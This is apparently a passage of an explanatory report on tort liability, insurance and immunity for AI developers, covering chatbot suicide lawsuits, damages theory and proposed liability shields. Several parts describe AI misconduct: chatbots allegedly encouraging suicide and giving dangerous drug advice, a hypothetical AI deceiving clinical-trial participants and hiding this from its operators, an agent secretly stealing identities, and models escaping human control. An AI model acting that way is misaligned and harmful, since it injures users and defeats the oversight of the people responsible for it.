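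A 2025 California law also bars a company from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Damages and internal documents

A successful plaintiff can recover compensation and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages. Plaintiffs can also ask a judge to change what a company does. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT allegedly advised him on combining drugs. They want damages and a pause in the launch of ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

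Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. This matters a great deal in AI cases because much of the evidence is inside the company. The Raine complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Emails and test records could confirm or refute this. Plaintiffs have good reason to look for them, since evidence of recklessness can increase damages.

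Courts can order disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared an ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation. Edelson, who also represents her, said the company had refused to act for months.

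The public often sees little of this evidence. Adam Raine's full chat logs are under seal, and a settlement can end a case before trial. Discovery can also discourage companies from studying their own products, since a test that finds a danger may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. This is the main reason Ramakrishnan considers liability partly perverse. A law that requires testing would weaken the incentive to avoid it.

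### Settlements and product changes

Most viable tort claims settle, and those that don't can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. Garcia settled after 15 months. A settlement compensates the family sooner but sets no precedent for the next family's case. Social media companies have settled too. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports a confidential deal a month before the trial date. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the sweeping changes Meta agreed to in August 2026 to protect children on its platforms.

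AI companies changed their chatbots before any court ordered them to. In September 2025, weeks after the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and said ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with users under 18. Thubron credits the lawsuit with these changes, and the timing supports this. A month later, OpenAI relaxed other restrictions on conversations about mental health.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility like this. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, objects that minors could still use other features, including one that produces romantic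 and explicit stories.

Character.AI faced pressure from lawmakers as well as lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions both. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in the same month as the company's announcement, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before it. The suits very likely contributed to the company's decision, but nobody can say whether they would have been enough without the threat of legislation.

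Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing legal claims, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The company hopes to resolve all the remaining claims in the bankruptcy, including the states' claims.

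### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) find in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, though each state filed in its own courts.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. As evidence of a false image of safety, they cite OpenAI's nonprofit origins, an unkept pledge to devote more computing to safety research, and an app rating that allowed children of 12 or 13. They describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper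 consent. Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and the states also cite the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had defended ChatGPT in May, when Sam Nelson's parents sued. CNA quotes a spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide users to real-world help.

A state that sues over deception has to show that the company's claims were false or misleading. It generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest question in Raine. But a deception claim is weaker against a company that promises little, and nine courts may reach different conclusions about the same statements.

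In the same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, so California's courts may set standards for users abroad.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis for suing AI developers. Negligence covers many kinds of carelessness that product liability law might not cover, such as poor protection of model weights or a dangerous experiment inside the company.

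Under negligence, a court can also consider benefits to other people. A model that finds software flaws can help thousands of hospitals protect themselves and a few criminals attack them. If the developer had to pay for every attack but earned only a fraction of what the hospitals gained, it might withhold a function that does more good than harm. A court judging negligence can count the hospitals' loss of that function as part of the burden of a precaution.

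His next argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the company no reason to choose the safer one, because either disaster would take everything it has. Negligence does give it a reason, because the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. This assumes that the company trusts juries to notice the difference.

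Weil objects that negligence law examines a company's precautions, not its decision to build a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drugmaker can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer for releases, but it is less certain that a jury would question a decision to begin a research project.

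Ramakrishnan qualifies his defense because he thinks existing law requires too much of some victims. If a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behavior alone, without expert testimony about how the company trained the model. Experts may be hard to find, since many independent testers once worked for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to test new models. The company could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

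He also suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators. He concludes that even with these changes, lawsuits cannot replace rules set in advance.

### Whether courts can set AI standards

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) questions whether courts should take the lead. Safety practices are still developing and models behave unpredictably, so a judge without technical training could shape the industry by accident. State laws may also conflict, and small companies can't afford as many lawyers as large ones. The essay argues for clear federal rules and warns that vague duties could produce paperwork instead of safety.

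Courts already decide difficult cases about drugs and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses, and van der Merwe and colleagues argue that many separate courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Cases also vary in how much expertise they demand. Jurors can judge whether a chatbot should have kept discussing suicide with a 16-year-old, but they would find it much harder to decide how many biological tests a developer should run before a release, and a wrong answer there could do far more harm.

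Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle nationwide that AI systems are to be treated as products, and it would let people sue developers under federal law over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Courts would still have to decide what makes a model's design defective. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

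### Europe's new product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet, so OpenAI could not escape the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

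The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, which resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, so a teenager with a diagnosed illness might have a claim without physical injury.

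European companies will still have defenses. The directive does not treat pure information as a product, so a developer may argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like the text of a book. In many countries, a company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring AI lawsuits that require proof of fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025, so national law still governs those suits. A business that loses money to a fraudulent AI agent, for example, cannot claim under the new product law, which compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial loss.

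## Harms too large for a company to pay for

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. OpenAI could afford to compensate a family whose child died after talking to ChatGPT, but no company could afford to compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell worked out when society should rely on liability and when it should set safety rules in advance, and his analysis applies closely to AI.

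### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two systems on who knows more about a risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best when a company knows more about its risks than officials do, because the company can compare the cost of each precaution with the damages it expects to pay. AI developers usually know more about small harms and most catastrophic ones, but government agencies often know more about weapons and foreign hackers.

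A leading AI developer can afford to compensate a thousand injured users, but a disaster that killed a million people could bankrupt any developer. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a smaller company can run out of money while ordinary claims are still pending.

Even a rich company has less reason to be careful if it expects not to be sued. In the suicide cases, chat records identify the company, but there may be no similar record if an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

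For small harms, liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator would have to watch thousands of AI products, most of which hurt nobody. For catastrophes, cost favors regulation, because only about five companies lead frontier development and supervising them would cost little compared with the damage a catastrophe could do.

Liability therefore suits most small AI harms, but for catastrophes, every test except knowledge favors rules set in advance. Shavell found that existing law broadly follows this pattern, with courts handling typical accidents and regulators directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

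Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, explains why it is usually better to combine regulation and liability than to use either alone. A regulator does not know each company's risks, so a single rule will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability adjusts to each company's risks, but it is a weaker deterrent when a company might escape suit or go bankrupt. Under a combined system, the rule sets a minimum for companies with little to lose from a lawsuit, and the threat of lawsuits gives unusually risky companies a reason to do more. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable verdicts can discourage companies from doing useful work. It may therefore be worth finding out in advance how risky companies are and setting safety standards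 accordingly.

### A $50 billion firm and a $1 trillion disaster

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so any harm beyond that point costs them nothing. Common Dreams notes that the law grants this protection on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some form of compensation will deal with the harm.

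Suppose a firm worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. (All the numbers are invented.) Safety work costing $2 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%.

- Society's expected loss would fall from $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) to $5 billion, a gain of $5 billion.
- The firm's expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion) to $0.25 billion, a gain of $0.25 billion.

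The firm won't spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it skips work that society would gladly pay for. Higher damages would change nothing, because the firm already stands to lose everything. A richer firm would decide differently:

| Firm's worth | What the safety work saves the firm | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | It breaks even |
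| $1 trillion or more | $5 billion | Yes |

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Common Dreams cited an expected value of nearly $2 trillion. A company worth that much has enough to lose to have a reason to do the work in this example. The people it harmed might still go unpaid, because much of its value is expected profit that a disaster could wipe out.

Some catastrophes would exceed even that value. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a model had a 1% chance of causing that much harm, halving the chance would be worth $80 billion to society but only $10 billion to a company worth $2 trillion.

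Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, doubts that inability to pay is the main problem for the largest developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion judgment, though many start-ups could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free.

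These pressures can make a company careless even if it could pay every claim. But private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which is small compared with the disasters in the example.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that courts or legislatures could adapt tort law to very large harms. Developers would be strictly liable. After a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. The law would also require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

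Weil considers strict liability easier to apply than negligence because courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing models that mostly benefit other people. Weil would reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could hurt potential victims if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth. His concern seems strongest for common injuries that people can readily insure themselves against.

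To show how the punitive damages would work, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its operators might have done far worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

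An award of $2 billion is enough only if an accident like this was almost certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the developer would expect to pay just $0.2 billion and would plan accordingly. Full deterrence requires a larger award:

**award = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident**

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion imposes a catastrophic risk with an expected cost of $10 billion. If a related smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages for that accident must be $100 billion to make the firm bear that expected cost. That is twice what the firm is worth, so it could not pay the punitive damages in full, just as it could not pay for the catastrophe itself.

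The threat could still lead the firm to do some safety work. Suppose the $2 billion of work also halves the chance of the smaller accident, from 10% to 5%. This cuts the firm's expected losses by about $2.5 billion (5% of $50 billion), so the firm does the work. But it would refuse to pay $3 billion for the same protection, even though society would gain $5 billion from it.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil acknowledges a limit of this kind. If 1,000 smaller accidents happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If only ten happen, as in the example, the limit is ten times. The threat of punitive damages then covers at most $500 billion of harm (ten times the firm's $50 billion), or half of the disaster. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider government approval before release as a backstop.

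Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train a model not to deceive trial participants but leave it just as likely to escape human control later. Weil replied to this objection online that he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but juries would also have to estimate how much those measures would reduce the larger risk.

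Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change that requirement, but the Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would satisfy due process. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples, but no state law can override the constitutional limit.

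### A fee paid in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the same constitutional problem and doubts that punitive damages would send companies a clear signal. He suspects companies might consider it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. He proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge them a fee for each training run above a computing threshold.

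Independent experts and the developers would estimate the risks in a regular survey. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Trout recommends spending some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers.

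In the running example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion without the safety work and $5 billion with it. The firm can afford either fee, and spending $2 billion on the safety work lowers the fee by $5 billion. The plan does not depend on a near miss or on a jury's estimate of the risk.

But the fee rewards a company's precautions only if the experts learn about them and lower their estimates. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for better training methods, a measure that reveals little about those precautions. He also says the survey method needs more testing. Congress might balk at charging a company a fifth of its value to train one model.

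### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that a company pays now. If the premium falls when the company is careful, the company has a reason to take precautions even if it could never pay for a disaster itself. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers reduce harm only if they encourage more care than it discourages.

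Trout's 2025 paper gathers mixed evidence on whether insurance reduces harm. In one American study, drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer became 30% safer. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Several studies suggest that insurance reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, some studies found little benefit from insurance, or even an increase in pollution.

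Insurers have also failed badly. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, which reduced the clients' liability without making anyone safer. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to change what companies did. Insurers didn't anticipate the September 11 attacks or the long lockdowns of 2020, though governments and markets did no better.

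From cases like these Trout infers when insurers are likely to reduce harm:

| | More likely to reduce harm | Less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | A few very large ones | Many small ones |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a company that its customers own | A subsidiary that insures only its parent company |
| Liability rule | Clear and strict | Vague enough for lawyers to reduce payouts |
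| Competition | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety research | Rivals copy the research and undercut the price |
| Type of risk | People know about it but cannot measure it well | Nobody has thought of it |

Trout would therefore require insurance only from the few frontier developers and only for specific catastrophes, with coverage of at least about $2 billion each. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. He argues that a broader requirement with coverage limits of about $100 million would mostly rearrange existing coverage.

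Few insurers would volunteer to cover harms this large. Some told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of that amount. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, but he expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to force insurers to form a pool. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in this market, though his company did not fund the paper.

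The largest disasters would still cause more damage than insurance could cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil put the ceiling for current policies at about $10 billion, and Trout thinks a company with several policies might reach $20 billion at most. Suppose the $50 billion firm has $20 billion of insurance as well as its own assets. The safety work would then save the firm and its insurer a combined $0.35 billion (0.5% of $70 billion), still far less than $2 billion. Once damage exceeds the policy limit, the insurer has no more reason than the firm to prevent further damage.

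Weil now accepts that insurance covers only part of the problem. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers should replace the licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. The product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 because fire insurers needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. For risks too remote to affect the premium, Weil would keep some public oversight and make insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

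He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses also reduce catastrophic risks. Stronger containment, for example, would help against both a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and a much worse escape. The overlap is smaller for biological weapons. Blocking dangerous questions about viruses prevents few ordinary insurance claims, so an insurer with a limited policy has little reason to pay for it.

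Weil and Trout also disagree about competition among insurers. Weil expects it to make premiums accurate, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money. Trout worries that insurers entering a new market will underprice their policies to win customers, and he prefers a single specialized insurer. A monopoly works best with strict liability. Under negligence, courts compare a company with its industry, so an insurer that covers every developer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

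### Exclusions and new policies

Companies already have some insurance for AI losses, often under policies that do not mention AI. Trout reported in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. But insurers had begun to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

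Catastrophes were mostly uninsured already. Trout is all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit what an insurer pays for a single error. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Other insurers sell coverage designed for AI. Weil's 2026 essay reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers have added coverage for security failures caused by AI and for fraud that uses faked voices or video. These policies show that insurers will sell coverage without long records of past losses. But the policies cover business losses, not mass deaths, and Weil doubts that developers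 will buy catastrophe coverage voluntarily, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose.

### The nuclear industry's shared insurance

American nuclear operators insure each other. In the industry's early years, utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not provide. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps their total liability.

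Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each site has a $500 million policy from private insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's large reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the second layer can provide about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, consistent with the more than $16 billion given in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

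If an accident caused $10 billion in damage, the site's insurance policy would pay the first $0.5 billion, and the operators of the 95 reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. Damage of $30 billion would exhaust both layers of coverage. The operators would owe nothing more, and Congress would have to decide how to help the remaining victims.

This system gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of all the others. The private policies come from a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and charges lower premiums to those its inspectors find safer. But the same plants are also under strict federal regulation, so it is hard to tell how much safety the insurance adds. The government's own early insurance program instead set fees by a reactor's maximum power output, which, as Trout (2024) points out, gave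 operators no reason to run a finished plant more carefully.

AI has too few leading developers for payments the size of the nuclear industry's to be enough. If five companies paid $158 million each, they would raise $0.79 billion. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, they would have to pay $200 billion each. A post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes something similar, making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. The model is state associations in which insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer.

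Suppose five firms are each worth $200 billion, and one of them is considering $2 billion of safety work. If it were liable alone, the work would save it only $1 billion, so it would not go ahead. If all five shared liability, the work would save them $5 billion in total, and the other four would have good reason to insist on it or help pay for it. But they would need to inspect a rival's secrets to know what to ask for, and a careless firm could bankrupt a careful one. A shared insurer could inspect the firms without passing on their secrets.

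In 2024 Weil rejected Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argued that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe. He also thought that regulators knew how to make reactors safe, but that nobody knew how to make very capable AI safe. By 2026 he favored borrowing Price-Anderson's shared payments.

He also suggests a public backstop like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which has the government share extreme losses from terrorism. That program caps payouts at $100 billion a year, but Congress could set a different cap for AI. A backstop would help victims, but giving it to developers for free would encourage carelessness. Trout notes that governments can rarely refuse to help after a major disaster, so taxpayers already carry this risk without being paid for it.

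### Extinction, untraceable causes and juries

Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might still stop the courts from working. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents, to make a developer pay for such a risk before the worst happens. But there might be no smaller accident first, perhaps because a model behaves well until it can do great damage. Common Dreams argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, so only rules set in advance can deal with an existential risk. It would still require developers to carry insurance as a condition of a license.

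Weil concedes more about harms that nobody can trace to a developer, and accepts that open-weight models may need direct regulation because of them. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous model to stay ahead. A victim of OpenAI's model could not plausibly sue Meta, even though Meta added to the danger. A foreign developer with no property in the United States could also ignore an American court's judgment. Weil suggests a treaty requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

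Legislatures could make some of the remaining cases easier to prove. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something wrongful that its user neither intended nor could have foreseen. If a user asked an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities, the bill would let the victims recover damages from the developer without showing which precaution the developer had failed to take. They would still have to find out that the agent was responsible.

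Juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that did not happen, and experts disagree about that chance. In the clinical trial, an estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also need such estimates to decide how strict to be, and must make them earlier, before a failure has revealed something about the system's dangers. In the AXRP interview, he adds that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect.

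This reply works only for companies that can pay the largest awards. Suppose a risk warrants $60 billion in damages, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $100 billion. The average award is correct, but a firm worth $50 billion would pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. Bankruptcy reduces what the firm pays when an award is too high, but nothing increases what it pays when an award is too low, so even unbiased juries would deter it too little.

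## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for supervision

American law shields arms producers from many of the kinds of lawsuits that supporters of AI liability want to rely on. Court rulings provide most of the protection for defense contractors, and a 2005 statute protects gunmakers. Several proposals would give AI developers similar protection, usually only if they accept some outside checks or publish more about their models.

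### The government contractor defense

In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the military's contract called for a hatch that opened outward. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law can override state tort law in a dispute like this.

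Sikorsky could not have obeyed both its contract and a state-law duty to build a different hatch. Nobody can sue the federal government over a policy decision such as the choice of a helicopter design, and the majority did not want state courts to punish the same decision by making the manufacturer pay for it. A contractor has a defense against a claim of defective design if it meets three conditions:

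1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Under these conditions, a contractor is protected from liability for choices the government made, but not for bad workmanship or for hiding a danger. But the third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that tests its product less has less to disclose.

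The U.S. Supreme Court limited the defense further in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor. Six justices let the suit continue because Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. They also repeated that the Boyle defense generally does not cover stock products or features that the specifications leave open. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature.

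Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such suits would draw state courts into judging military decisions in a war zone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could pass a law giving contractors the broader protection the majority refused.

### The statute that protects gunmakers

In the 1990s American cities began suing the gun industry over the cost of crime. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 stores and 4 distributors in 1998, arguing that the trade was a public nuisance that burdened the city's police, firefighters and public hospital. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in response to such suits. The Act bars most claims against gunmakers and dealers when someone else uses a gun to commit a crime.

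The protection from lawsuits has several exceptions. A buyer can still sue for breach of contract or warranty. An injured person can sue over a defective gun, unless the shot was a deliberate crime. A dealer is liable for handing a gun to someone the dealer should know is likely to misuse it. The most disputed exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation causes the harm. Senator Carl Levin proposed another exception for gross negligence, but Congress left it out.

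Courts disagree about which laws count as laws on sale or marketing. A federal appeals court ruled that New York City could not use a general criminal nuisance law. But Connecticut's highest court let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue under the state's unfair trade practices law. The families alleged that advertisements for the rifle promoted illegal violence. The manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

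Mexico tried to use the same exception in 2021. It sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly helped dealers sell guns to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the Act bars the suit (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice just by failing to make independent retailers obey the law (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). A plaintiff with better evidence of active help could still use the exception.

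The two protections differ in what the public gets in return. A defense contractor is protected only for features that the government reviewed and approved, while a gunmaker is protected for its whole lawful business, even though federal law barely regulates its products. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that PLCAA increased the supply of handguns. This is some evidence that immunity encourages production, which helps the public only if the extra products do more good than harm.

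The reasoning behind PLCAA fits most frontier developers poorly. Congress said it was protecting companies from paying for harm caused solely by other people. A gunmaker usually sells through dealers and has no contact with the person who fires the gun. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can screen a request, refuse it and close the user's account. A company that publishes a model's weights is more like a gunmaker, because it can't watch or stop people who run the model on their own machines.

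### Four proposals for AI developers

| Proposal | Condition | Protection | What victims could still sue over | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework (2025) | Certification, with yearly audits, by a private body that the government licenses | No tort liability for customers' misuse of a model | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit, and accidents in the developer's own use of a model | A proposal in a research paper |
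| California SB 813 (2025) | Voluntary certification by a private body that the state designates | Easier defense against suits over injury or property damage | Carelessness that the victim can prove despite the certificate | Stalled in committee in 2025 and appears to have died with the 2025–26 session |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Published documents on the model's design, testing and known failures | Immunity for errors when a professional uses the model to serve a client | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud, and harm to people who use a model without a professional | Lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it |
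| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | A published safety plan and transparency report | No liability for the largest disasters | Intentional or reckless harm, and all smaller harms | In a Senate committee in April, with no reported progress since |

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. A person who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a certified AI developer should have the same protection. He argues that if someone sold spring water that gave people intelligence, it would make no sense to hold the seller liable for everything buyers later did with that intelligence. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. If a firm using Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm.

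The telephone comparison is only partly convincing because AI developers, unlike telephone companies and gunmakers, can often see and refuse a harmful request. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His plan therefore depends on how strict the certification is. Developers could choose among competing private bodies, which might attract customers by being lenient. To discourage this, the government could revoke a careless body's license, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection.

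Revoking a private body's license might be too severe a penalty to use. There are only about five leading developers, so revoking one license could suddenly expose two or three of them to lawsuits. A smaller penalty, such as a fine, would be more credible.

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though a victim could have tried to rebut this with evidence. This protection is weaker than Ball's shield, because a certified company could still lose in court. Fathom, the group Ball is affiliated with, backed the bill.

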